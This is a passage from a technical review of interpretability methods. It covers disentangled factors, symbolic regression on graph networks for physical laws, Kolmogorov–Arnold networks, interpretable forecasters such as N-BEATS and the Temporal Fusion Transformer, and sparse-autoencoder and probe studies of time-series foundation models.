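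The factors also show how many of a layer's dimensions represent each property. In an autoencoder for coloured digits, which has to reproduce the colours, Esser and colleagues estimated that 12 of the 64 dimensions represent the digit and 19 the colour. In a classifier that recognises the digit whatever its colour, they estimated 22 for the digit and 11 for the colour.

Translating activations to factors and back returns the original activations, so the network's accuracy can't change. Unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network uses the factors. The classifier's layer still contains information about colour, and $T$ can extract it whether or not later layers respond to it. Swapping the colour factor and running those layers could show that they do.

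### Why factors need supervision or assumptions

Esser and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't use pairs. It makes the factors independent and leaves users to find out afterwards what each one means. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence isn't enough to identify the factors. For any two or more independent factors $z$ with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $g$ such that $g(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, even though each new factor depends on all the old ones almost everywhere.

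Suppose that digit $z_1$ and colour $z_2$ are independent and have standard normal distributions. Then so do

$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Changing $z_1'$ now changes both digit and colour. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces exactly the same images, so no number of images can determine which pair of factors is meaningful. The training loss in Esser and colleagues' version without pairs can't determine this either, because it depends only on the length of $T(z)$ and on how much $T$ stretches volumes, and rotating the factors changes neither.

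Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with the leading unsupervised methods. The random starting weights and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels.

The theorem still allows several ways to find meaningful factors. Pairs of images that share a property rule out the mixed factors, because two images of the same digit in different colours have the same $z_1$ but different $z_1'$. The known angles in Worrall and colleagues' training data have a similar effect. Assumptions about the data can also replace labels. If the data are a linear mixture of independent sources, at most one of which is normally distributed, independent component analysis recovers the sources up to their order and scale. An unsupervised method can also find meaningful factors if its architecture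 happens to suit the data, but someone then has to check them against labelled examples.

### The cost in accuracy

Esser and colleagues argue that changing an architecture to make it more interpretable always involves a trade-off with performance. Results for image classifiers are mixed.

| Task | More constrained network | Less constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, about 6 million parameters | CRATE: 66.7% | Vision transformer: 71.5% |
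| ImageNet, about 22 million parameters | CRATE: 70.8% | Vision transformer: 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CRATE with the sign of the attention step corrected: 81.5% | CRATE: 86.7% |
| Rotated digits | Convolutional network with rotating features: 97.9% | Convolutional network trained on extra rotated copies: 96.5% |

CRATE as implemented departs from its derivation in a second way, which complicates the CIFAR-10 comparison. It replaces the bases that should produce the attention output with a freely learned matrix. Hu, Zou and Xu also trained a version with the prescribed bases and the wrong sign, which reached only 76.9 percent accuracy. From that baseline, correcting the sign to match the objective raised accuracy by almost five points, while using the free matrix, which departs from the derivation, raised it by almost ten.

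A constraint seems to help when it states something true about the task. Rotating a digit doesn't change which digit it is, and there were only 10,000 training images to learn this from. Networks designed for rotation scored higher still, up to 98.8 percent. Removing the constants from a denoiser similarly helped at noise levels not seen in training, since the right way to clean an image doesn't depend on its overall brightness. CRATE's objective is a proposal about what good representations look like, and it may be incomplete, since the networks that follow it are less accurate.

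## Turning a trained network into a formula

The designs in the previous section fix the form of a network's parts before training. Researchers can also let a part learn freely and then search for a short equation that reproduces its behavior. They can compare this equation with theory and work out its consequences on paper. Most tests of this approach come from physics, where the correct equation is often known.

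### How symbolic regression works

*Symbolic regression* searches for both the form of an equation, such as a line, a fraction or an exponential, and the coefficients that fit it to data. Linear regression adjusts only the coefficients of a straight line. Programs such as Eureqa and PySR use a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random equations, favours those that fit well for their length, and creates new ones by changing an operator or swapping parts between two equations.

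Longer equations can usually fit better, so the program returns the most accurate one it found at each length, counted in operators, constants and variables. Someone then has to choose. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, take the equation with the highest score

$$\frac{\ln E_{\text{shorter}}-\ln E}{c-c_{\text{shorter}}},$$

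where $E$ is the error, $c$ is the length, and the subscript refers to the next shorter equation on the list. An equation scores well if a few extra symbols reduce the error by a large factor.

The number of possible equations grows exponentially with the number of variables. When Cranmer and colleagues gave Eureqa the raw data from simulations of six interacting particles, it found only meaningless equations that fit poorly. They instead train a network whose structure splits the problem into parts, then search for an equation for each part. If each of two parts requires a search through a billion equations, searching separately means checking two billion equations instead of a billion times a billion combinations.

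### Messages that turn out to be forces

The network is a graph network, which treats particles as nodes and pairs of particles as edges. For each pair, an edge network $\phi^e$ takes the properties $v_i$ of the receiving particle and $v_j$ of the sending one, such as position, mass and charge, and computes a vector called a message. A node network $\phi^v$ turns the sum of the incoming messages into the particle's acceleration:

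$$\hat a_i=\phi^v\Big(v_i,\ \sum_{j\neq i}\phi^e(v_i,v_j)\Big)$$

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. The forces from other particles add up to a net force, and dividing it by the mass gives the acceleration. But training compares only the predicted accelerations with the correct ones, so the messages need not be forces.

Cranmer and colleagues therefore restricted the messages. The "bottleneck" version limits each message to as many numbers as space has dimensions, two or three. The "L1" version allows 100 numbers but adds their absolute values to the training loss, which pushes the unnecessary ones to zero. A third version, "KL", treats messages as random and penalises the information they carry.

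A short argument shows why a compact message has to be a force. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours, and ignore the mass. A single neighbour with message $e_1$ exerts the force $f_1=\phi^v(e_1)$. For two neighbours,

$$\phi^v(e_1+e_2)=f_1+f_2=\phi^v(e_1)+\phi^v(e_2),$$

so $\phi^v$ must be linear in the messages. If a message has as many components as the force, this linear function can be inverted, and each message is the true force multiplied by a matrix. With 100 unrestricted components there is no unique inverse, and the messages can contain almost anything that the node network ignores or cancels.

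### A spring and an inverse-square force

In one set of two-dimensional simulations, springs of natural length 1 connect all the particles. If the sender is at displacement $(\Delta x,\Delta y)$ and distance $r$ from the receiver, the force on the receiver is

$$F=2\Big(1-\frac1r\Big)(\Delta x,\Delta y).$$

For the strongest message component in the L1 network, Eureqa found an equation equivalent to

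$$\phi_1=0.60\Big(1-\frac1r\Big)\Delta x+\Big(1.36-\frac{1.37}{r}\Big)\Delta y-0.0025,$$

which is almost exactly $0.30F_x+0.68F_y$. For a sender 3 units to the right and 4 units up, $r$ is 5 and the force is (4.8, 6.4). The combination of forces gives 5.79, and Eureqa's equation gives 5.78. Eureqa had no information about springs, though Cranmer and colleagues did help it by supplying the displacement and distance instead of raw positions.

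The choice of equation can be less clear. For an inverse-square force, the message should have the form $m_2(a_1\Delta x+a_2\Delta y)/r^3$, where $m_2$ is the sender's mass. The power is three because one factor of $r$ converts the displacement into a unit vector. The table shows some of the candidates for the two-dimensional case, with scores calculated from the full list.

| Length | Equation | Mean error | Score |
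|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $-184\,\Delta y/r^2$ | 914 | 0.25 |
| 12 | $-142\,m_2\Delta y/r^3$ | 160 | 0.44 |
| 18 | $(3.61+20.9\,\Delta x-154\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 42.3 | 0.25 |
| 20 | $(6.07+19.9\,m_2\Delta x-154\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| 22 | the same form with an added constant | 18.0 | 0.01 |

By these numbers, the equation of length 12 scores slightly better under the rule. It has the right dependence on distance and mass but leaves out the horizontal displacement. The equation of length 20 is nine times as accurate but contains a small extra term that doesn't belong in the law. Either equation would lead a physicist to the inverse-square law.

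### How often the method recovers the law

For each version, Cranmer and colleagues tried to recover four forces in both two and three dimensions, making eight attempts in total. They also measured how well a linear combination of the true forces fits the messages.

| Version | Laws recovered | Fit of messages to forces ($R^2$) | Prediction error, 2D spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0 of 8 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.047 |
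| Bottleneck | 8 of 8 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.046 |
| L1 | 6 of 8 | 0.98 to 1.00, but below 0.01 for electric charges | 0.045 |
| KL | 4 of 8 | 0.19 to 0.88 | 1.7 |

The unrestricted network predicted the spring system as well as the two best versions, but nobody could have read a force law from its messages. The bottleneck worked every time, but it requires the user to know the number of dimensions. In *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), a version that removes message components during training recovered all four force laws tested without this knowledge.

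### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without a known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how dense the surroundings of a halo are compared with the average, $\delta_i$, from its neighbours. They trained an L1 network on a simulation with 215,854 halos. Only one of the 100 message components carried information, and symbolic regression on the two parts of the network gave

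$$\hat\delta_i=C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,\lvert r_i-r_j\rvert)^{C_7}},$$

where $M$ is a halo's mass, $r$ its position and the $C$s are fitted constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that the researchers had designed by hand.

The researchers describe a neighbour's contribution as falling with distance, which makes physical sense. But the fitted exponent $C_7$ is 20.3, so the contribution is nearly constant up to a certain distance, and beyond that, doubling the distance divides it by more than a million. The sum is therefore close to the one in the hand-designed formula, which adds up all mass within 20 distance units. The new formula differs mainly in adding a constant to each neighbour's mass and dividing by a term that grows with the halo's own mass. The sharp cutoff may also come from the target, because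 the researchers had smoothed the density before training.

To test generalisation, they removed the densest 20 percent of halos, trained a new network on the rest, and extracted a formula again. It had the same form as before.

| | Error on training halos | Error on the denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on halos within the training range and much more accurate on halos outside it. This makes the formula a better model of dark matter, but a poor description of the network outside that range.

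### Gravitation from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained the network on 30 years of positions from NASA's Horizons system, sampled every 30 minutes. These positions come from orbit models fitted to observations, so the data already reflect the law of gravitation, but the network was not given the masses.

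This network has more physics built into it than Cranmer and colleagues' network did. The edge network computes one vector per pair of bodies, and the second body receives its exact opposite, as Newton's third law requires. The network then sums the vectors for each body and divides by a learned number, which plays the role of mass in Newton's second law. Random rotations of the data during training discourage the network from treating any direction as special.

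PySR tested more than 100 million equations on the edge network's outputs, and the best-scoring one was Newton's law:

$$\vec F=-\frac{G\,M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r$$

The learned masses were off by 9.1 percent on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge network with the equation and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6 percent. The network's predicted orbits drifted from the true ones after several months, while the equation with the refitted masses predicted three years of orbits as accurately as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

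The largest errors in mass were for bodies that barely affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The orbits contain little information about these masses, so a better network could not have avoided the errors. Lemos and colleagues stress that the method succeeded only because of the built-in physics. The existence of forces was built in, and the network learned how the force depends on distance and mass.

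### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) in 2024 to make a whole network convertible into a formula. It takes its name from a theorem that, as *KAGNNs* (2024) sets out, builds a function of $d$ variables from one-variable functions and addition:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{2d+1}\Phi_i\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_{ij}(x_j)\Big)$$

The theorem holds for continuous functions, but the one-variable functions can be extremely irregular. KANs use simpler ones and stack more layers. Instead of multiplying its input by a weight, each connection in a KAN applies its own learned curve, and the units only add. *On Training of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives the curve as

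$$\phi(x)=w_b\,\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}+w_s\sum_i c_iB_i(x),$$

where the $B_i$ are splines, smooth bumps that each cover a short interval, and training adjusts the weights $w_b$, $w_s$ and $c_i$.

A KAN can multiply two positive numbers with three curves. Two logarithms feed one hidden unit, which adds them, and an exponential turns the sum into the product. A trained network would contain only approximations of these curves, probably along with many useless ones. To simplify the network, the user trains it with a penalty that flattens unneeded curves, then prunes units whose incoming or outgoing curves are weaker than a threshold. For each remaining curve, the user fits $c\,g(ax+b)+d$ with each function $g$ from a list of named functions and keeps one that fits well. Further training adjusts the constants.

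The names can be misleading, because over a short range many functions look alike. Between 1 and 2, for example, a parabola matches the logarithm to within about 0.01. The network can also compute the same product in a different way, as

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2,$$

with squares and no logarithms. Both formulas are correct, so finding a logarithm in a KAN does not show that logarithms matter in the system that produced the data.

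Later comparisons have mostly measured accuracy. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of computation. KANs did better only at representing symbolic formulas, while ordinary networks generally did better on images, text, audio and other machine-learning tasks. Ordinary networks also matched or beat KANs on formulas when they used splines as their nonlinear functions.

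The gap between KANs and ordinary networks is smaller in physics and engineering. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), ordinary networks were slightly but consistently more accurate, while the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) found that a KAN's lead over an ordinary network with default settings shrank to less than a ninth of its original size when the ordinary network was properly tuned. KANs still needed fewer parameters for the same accuracy at sizes between about 400 and 10,000 parameters. These comparisons don't show whether the formulas people extract from KANs are correct.

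### Good orbits without the law of gravitation

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a general-purpose network with no built-in physics would learn gravitation from orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens and predicted the next position with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. As in the Lorenz study, accurate forecasts did not show what the network had learned.

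Vafa and colleagues tested how the network adapts to new tasks. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. A network that has learned this should easily learn any simple function of these quantities. They made 100 small datasets, each using a different such function, and fine-tuned (continued training) a separate copy of the network on each. If the network had learned the mechanics, the copies should have treated situations with similar masses, positions and velocities alike, but often they did not.

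Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force and ran PySR on its predictions for five samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Equation for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| 1 | $\big(\sin(1/\sin(r-0.24))+1.45\big)\big/\big(1/r+m_2\big)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
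| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts the force from the two most similar known cases. The same search then found the correct law in all five samples.

They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, and three of the five equations don't even contain the distance. More likely, none of the equations describes the network, because its predictions are too irregular for a short equation. The control shows that the search works on accurate predictions, but the search can still return an arbitrary equation for inaccurate ones. The evidence against the network is its poor force predictions, and the equations add little to that evidence.

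A planet's positions reveal almost nothing about its mass, on which the force depends, because a light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same orbit around a much heavier sun. This could have made the test impossible to pass. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. In a separate test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces to remove the effect of mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the search returned $m_1e^{-r}$.

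Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the transformer's design. Its 7,000 tokens start out as unrelated vectors, so it has to learn from data which positions are close together. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues therefore used plain coordinates, and added noise to them during training so that the network learned to handle its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

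| Past positions available | Linear readout of the force ($R^2$) | Linear readout of the orbit's ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done, while one given only two positions seems to compute the force, as Newton would have. The long history gave better forecasts, so selecting networks by accuracy would have favoured the one without Newton's law.

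The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $a$ is the acceleration. Any accurate prediction from two positions therefore implicitly contains the force. A linear readout also shows only that the information is present, and Liu and colleagues did not use it to extract an equation. They explain well why the original network lacked a good map of space, but it remains open whether their two-position network would pass the fine-tuning test.

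### What a good fit guarantees

Symbolic regression fits an equation to a network's outputs on a sample of inputs. A good fit suggests that the two agree on similar inputs, but they can compute those values differently. A ReLU network, for example, approximates $1/r^2$ with straight segments. For $r$ far above the training range, the network's output continues in a straight line, while the equation keeps curving towards zero.

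The same difference appeared when Tan and colleagues trained a network on a single Lorenz trajectory embedded in higher-dimensional data. The network was more accurate on that trajectory than the equations they extracted from it, but the equations' average error over 200 other trajectories was much lower than the network's. The equations are therefore the better choice for forecasting, but no one could have told from them that the network fails on new trajectories.

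A stronger check is to replace part of the network with the equation that describes it and run the rest unchanged. Tan and colleagues' software does this automatically. If the network still performs well, the equation can do that part's job on the tested data, though the original part may have done it differently.

The rule for choosing an equation can also mislead. Tan and colleagues had a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, multiply three-digit numbers and ran symbolic regression on its answers. The correct product $x_0x_1$ was among the candidates, but the rule preferred

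$$x_0x_1+\frac{x_1}{1.66-31.3\sin x_0}.$$

They interpret the extra term as a systematic error in the model's arithmetic. However, the model is unlikely to compute a sine when it multiplies. The term may fit some scattered wrong answers, since sines and reciprocals were among the few functions the search could use. Vafa and colleagues' search could use the same functions.

Training the equation itself can avoid a mismatch between network and equation. *MorphingNet* (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026) uses units that can change gradually from exponentials to sine waves or power laws, so the network is a readable formula at every step of training. A final step rewrites the formula in a shorter form, which again needs checking against the original.

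The data may not single out one formula. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) applies symbolic regression to measurements of rotating galaxies to look for the relation between the observed acceleration and the acceleration that visible matter would cause. The method reproduces the known scale of this relation and the known ambiguity about its form, since more than one equation fits the measurements.

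## Forecasting time series: built-in components and features found afterwards

A short formula can describe a network well when the data follow a short law. No such law is known for grocery sales or electricity demand, so explanations of these forecasts usually aim for something simpler, such as separating a long-term trend from a seasonal pattern. Two designs from 2019 build explanations of this kind into the network. The leading forecasting models are now large pretrained networks without built-in explanations, so researchers have to look for trends and seasonal patterns inside them after training.

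### Trend and season as separate outputs

Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, built a forecaster from a chain of blocks. Each block passes a window of past values $x_\ell$ through four ordinary layers, which output two short lists of coefficients. The coefficients multiply a set of curves $v_i$ to produce a reconstruction of the window and one part of the forecast:

$$\hat x_\ell=\sum_i\theta^{b}_{\ell,i}\,v^{b}_i,\qquad \hat y_\ell=\sum_i\theta^{f}_{\ell,i}\,v^{f}_i$$

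The next block receives whatever the reconstruction missed, $x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell-\hat x_\ell$, and the final forecast is the sum of all the parts.

In the interpretable version, the designers choose the curves. For a forecast of $H$ steps, time $t$ runs from 0 to $(H-1)/H$. The first three blocks can output only a parabola, and the next three only a sum of waves:

$$\text{trend}=\theta_0+\theta_1t+\theta_2t^2,\qquad \text{season}=\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor H/2-1\rfloor}a_i\cos(2\pi it)+b_i\sin(2\pi it)$$

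A generic version learns its curves from data. The table shows the interpretable version's forecast for the last four of eight quarters of one series, scaled so that its largest value is 1.

| Quarter | Trend | Season | Forecast | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.886 | −0.029 | 0.857 | 0.895 |
| 6 | 0.890 | 0.034 | 0.924 | 0.982 |
| 7 | 0.896 | 0.082 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.905 | 0.016 | 0.921 | 0.911 |

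The generic version's forecasts for these quarters differ by at most 0.013, but each half of that network produces about half of the seasonal swing, so neither half has a clear meaning.

Fixing the curves reduced accuracy only a little. On the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition, both versions had an average error of 11.17 percent, lower than the competition winner's 11.37. The interpretable version did slightly worse on tourism data (18.97 against 18.47 percent) and clearly worse on electricity consumption (7.3 against 6.4 percent). The M4 figures are for the median forecast of 180 networks. Each network's forecast is the sum of its own trend and season, but the median forecast generally does not equal the median trend plus the median season, so it has no exact decomposition of its own.

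The fixed curves guarantee the shapes of the trend and the seasonal part, but they don't determine how the level of the series is split between them. Both formulas contain a constant, so the network can move the level from one part to the other without changing the forecast or the training loss. In one monthly example from Oreshkin and colleagues, the trend averages 0.89 and the seasonal part −0.15, so a reader who took the trend as the typical level would overestimate the average forecast by about 20 percent.

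The wavelengths also depend on the forecast horizon, not the calendar. An 18-month forecast uses waves of 18, 9, 6 months and so on, none of which lasts a year. For a yearly series, which can't have seasons, the "seasonal" blocks still added between 0.02 and 0.06 to each value.

The decomposition also doesn't explain why the network forecasts this trend. The four layers that compute the coefficients are as hard to interpret as any others. The denoisers in an earlier section have a similar limitation, because we can read the filter they apply but not how they compute it.

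### Weights on variables and past days

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, from Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, is meant to show which inputs a forecast draws on. At each time step, a small network looks at all the variables and gives each one a weight $v_j$. The weights are positive and sum to one. Another small network turns each variable into a vector $\xi_j$, and the model continues with the weighted sum:

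$$\xi=\sum_j v_j\,\xi_j$$

For grocery sales forecasts, the median weights among the past inputs were 0.32 for past sales, 0.14 for national holidays and 0.007 for the day of the week. Among the inputs known in advance, national holidays and promotions had the largest weights.

A recurrent layer then processes the sequence step by step, and an attention layer computes, for each future day $\tau$, a weighted sum over positions $n$ in the sequence:

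$$\beta(\tau)=\sum_n\alpha(n,\tau)\,\tilde\theta(n)$$

Ordinary transformers run several attention heads in parallel, and each head mixes different vectors, so no single weight measures the importance of a past day. Lim and colleagues make all heads mix the same vectors and average their weights. The averaged weights peaked at daily intervals for electricity and road traffic and, less clearly, at weekly intervals for groceries.

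Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain an output. One argument that they do is that the layer's output is exactly a sum weighted by them. The weights also affect accuracy. When Lim and colleagues replaced them with fixed weights that ignore the input, one measure of forecast error rose by more than 6 percent on average.

However, a large weight doesn't show what a vector contributed or whether later layers used it. In the electricity data, for example, each series has only one fixed input, the customer's identity. Its weight is always 1 because the weights must sum to 1, even if the network ignores it. Attention weights are also hard to interpret because the recurrent layer has already mixed information across days, so the vector at yesterday's position may mostly describe last week. Connections around the attention layer also allow the forecast to bypass it.

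The weights are easy to misread, as the tiny weight on the day of the week shows. Grocery sales have a strong weekly cycle, but a network can follow it by attending to sales seven days earlier, without using the weekday. Lim and colleagues judged the weights by whether they made intuitive sense. They removed whole mechanisms from the network but did not test the ranking by removing individual inputs in order of weight.

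### Forecasting as a choice among tokens

Both designs need training on data like the series they will forecast, but current forecasters such as Chronos-2 don't. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that the model forecasts 100 new series in under a second on one graphics processor and leads two standard benchmarks. The model has no component labelled "trend" or "season".

Its predecessor, which interpretability researchers have studied more closely, is a language model trained on numbers. *Chronos* (2024) describes the method as "regression via classification". The model divides a series by its mean absolute value $s$, sorts each result into one of 4,096 bins, and predicts the next bin as a language model predicts the next token. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) gives the range of the bins as about $-15s$ to $15s$. For a shop that sells an average of 200 units of an item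 per day, each bin is about 1.5 units wide, and the highest possible forecast is about 3,000 units.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct bin. If the model puts 60 percent on the correct bin, the loss is the same whether the other 40 percent is on the neighbouring bin or on one 2,000 units away. The model therefore has to learn from data which bins are close together, as the orbit-predicting transformer in the previous section had to.

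A forecast from this model therefore comes with class scores, but the score of one bin is rarely a useful scalar target, because moving from 200 units to 201.5 changes the bin without making any difference to the shop. Researchers instead measure how an intervention changes the forecast's error. Chronos-2 avoids the issue because it predicts quantiles, such as the value that sales have a 90 percent chance of staying below (*Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models*, 2026).

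### Removing features from Chronos

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained sparse autoencoders at six points in a version of Chronos with 710 million parameters. Each dictionary had 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. Mishra then set one feature at a time to zero, ran the rest of the model on readings from electricity transformers, and measured the change in error using CRPS, which extends the average absolute error to forecasts that give probabilities.

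These experiments covered three of the 24 encoder blocks, the last of which is block 23. The encoder processes the past values, and a decoder then produces the forecast.

| Encoder block | Median rise in error, one feature removed | Largest rise | Error as up to 64 features are removed together | Features with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 26.32 | from 7.05 to 21.54 | 4.9% |
| 11 | 1.26 | 38.61 | from 2.61 to 25.32 | 25.8% |
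| 23 | 2.98 | 11.65 | from 3.62 to 2.73 | 59.8% |

All 392 removals raised the error, and Mishra concludes that every tested feature is causally relevant. A second run on block 23 gives reason to doubt this. It tested 200 features on more data, and each removal raised the error by almost the same amount (mean 2.37, standard deviation 0.03). Removing all 200 together changed the error only from 3.59 to 3.58.

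The autoencoder probably caused most of the rise. Removing a feature requires replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is imperfect even when every feature is present. This would add the same error whichever of the 200 features was removed. It would also explain why the errors in the table start at different values for different blocks (7.05, 2.61 and 3.62), although the unmodified model has a single error. Mishra does not report a run with the reconstruction alone, which would have settled the question.

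The largest effects hold despite this objection. At block 11 the median rise was 1.26, so the reconstruction can't account for a rise of 38.61. Some features in the early and middle blocks clearly matter a lot on this dataset, while the features tested in the last block seem to matter little. Mishra suggests that removing features from the last block improves the forecast, but the improvement from 3.62 to 2.73 did not recur in the larger run.

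The evidence for what the important features mean is weaker. Mishra labelled features by correlating their activity with known properties of artificial series. At block 11, 1,024 features matched upward jumps in level and only 45 matched seasonality. Mishra infers that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on periodic patterns. But this inference rests on counting labels in an important layer, and three-quarters of that layer's features have no label. Removing the "level shift" and "seasonality" features separately would test the inference directly.

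### Whether forecasters need more features than dimensions

Researchers use sparse autoencoders because they expect *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, the toy weather layer in the first section represented rain, wind and storms with two units. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) argues that forecasting on the usual benchmarks doesn't require superposition.

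Yıldırım trained small one-layer versions of PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments, on eight datasets. For the widest layer of each network, Yıldırım trained dictionaries with half as many, just as many and four times as many directions as the layer has units. Replacing the activations with reconstructions raised the forecast error by at most 3.3 percent, and the smallest and largest dictionaries differed by only 0.214 percent on average. If the layer held many overlapping features, the half-size dictionary would have lost some of them and made the forecasts worse. The largest dictionary reconstructed the activations more accurately, so the extra detail it captured seems irrelevant to the forecast.

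In a second test, Yıldırım multiplied the ten most active features by five. The forecasts moved by 0.031 standard deviations of the data on average. The paper calls this minimal, but that depends on what the shift is compared with. In the worst case, a 336-step electricity forecast, the shift was 0.061 and the forecast's average error was 0.262, so the intervention moved the forecast by almost a quarter of its usual error.

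The one-layer networks closely matched the published three-layer ones on weather and electricity, but their squared error was 5 to 8 percent higher on traffic and up to 16 percent higher on one set of transformer readings. Yıldırım attributes the gaps to a lack of tuning for each dataset.

These results and Mishra's could both be correct, although they seem to conflict. Deleting single features had an enormous effect in Chronos, while amplifying ten together had little effect in Yıldırım's networks. The interventions differ, and so do the models, since Chronos learned from many kinds of data and has to forecast series it has never seen, while each of Yıldırım's networks learned one dataset. Neither result shows whether a large pretrained forecaster needs superposition. Yıldırım's dictionary test would be informative on Chronos, partly because it separately measures how much reconstruction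 itself worsens the forecasts.

### Reading a trend and responding to it

A simpler way to look for concepts is to train a *linear probe*, a linear regression that predicts a known property of a series from the network's activations. In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) trained probes on Chronos and another pretrained model, MOMENT, using seven kinds of artificial series. The probes recovered trends, jumps in level and the dependence of each value on the previous one from early layers, typically by the second. Changes in variance became easier to recover in deeper layers. Frequencies and stretched or compressed time were the hardest to recover.

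This places level shifts much earlier than Mishra's work, which found only 66 features for upward shifts at block 5 and 1,024 at block 11. The two methods measure different things, since a probe can combine hundreds of activations, whereas a label requires one feature that follows the concept by itself. The early readout is also not very surprising, because the size of a jump at a known time is the average after it minus the average before it, which a linear regression could compute from the raw series.

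Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, compared probes trained on the activations of Toto, a forecaster for data from computer systems, with models trained on the raw input. The probes were better at identifying how often a series was sampled, scoring 0.77 against 0.63, where 1 is perfect. The raw-input models were far better at identifying the number of variables in a series, scoring 0.96 against 0.47. The researchers also replaced part of Toto's activations with those from series that were about to show large spikes. The probe's prediction moved towards spikes as intended, but the forecasts did not consistently become spikier.

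Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, turned this into a framework with three separate measurements, which they applied to nine current forecasters, including Chronos-2. They generated series from known rules, each with a parameter such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation. A probe measures whether the parameter is readable from the activations. To measure the response, they generate two histories that differ only in this parameter and have the same random noise. They then compare the change in the forecast, $\Delta\hat y$, with the change in the true future, $\Delta y$, after subtracting the mean from each:

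$$u=\frac{\langle\Delta\hat y,\ \Delta y\rangle}{\lVert\Delta y\rVert^2}$$

Suppose that a steeper slope raises the next four true values by 5, 6, 7 and 8. A forecast that rises by 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5 has $u=0.5$, because it contains half the extra slope. A negative $u$ means the forecast tilts the wrong way. Yang and colleagues divide $u$ by the value for a reference forecaster that uses the rule.

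Readability was above 0.95 in 42 of 63 combinations of model and parameter (a value of 1 matches a reference that knows the rule), but the median response was only 0.46. The two measurements diverged widely for the slope of a linear trend.

| Forecaster | Slope readable from activations | Response of the forecast to the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
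| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 |

A probe can read the slope almost perfectly from Timer-XL's activations, yet a steeper rise in the past makes the model's forecast fall. TimesFM 3 has the least readable slope of all nine models, but its response is the closest to the reference. A probe can therefore overstate or understate what a model uses. The slope is just as readable from the raw input, so a high probe score here may only mean that the network has preserved the information.

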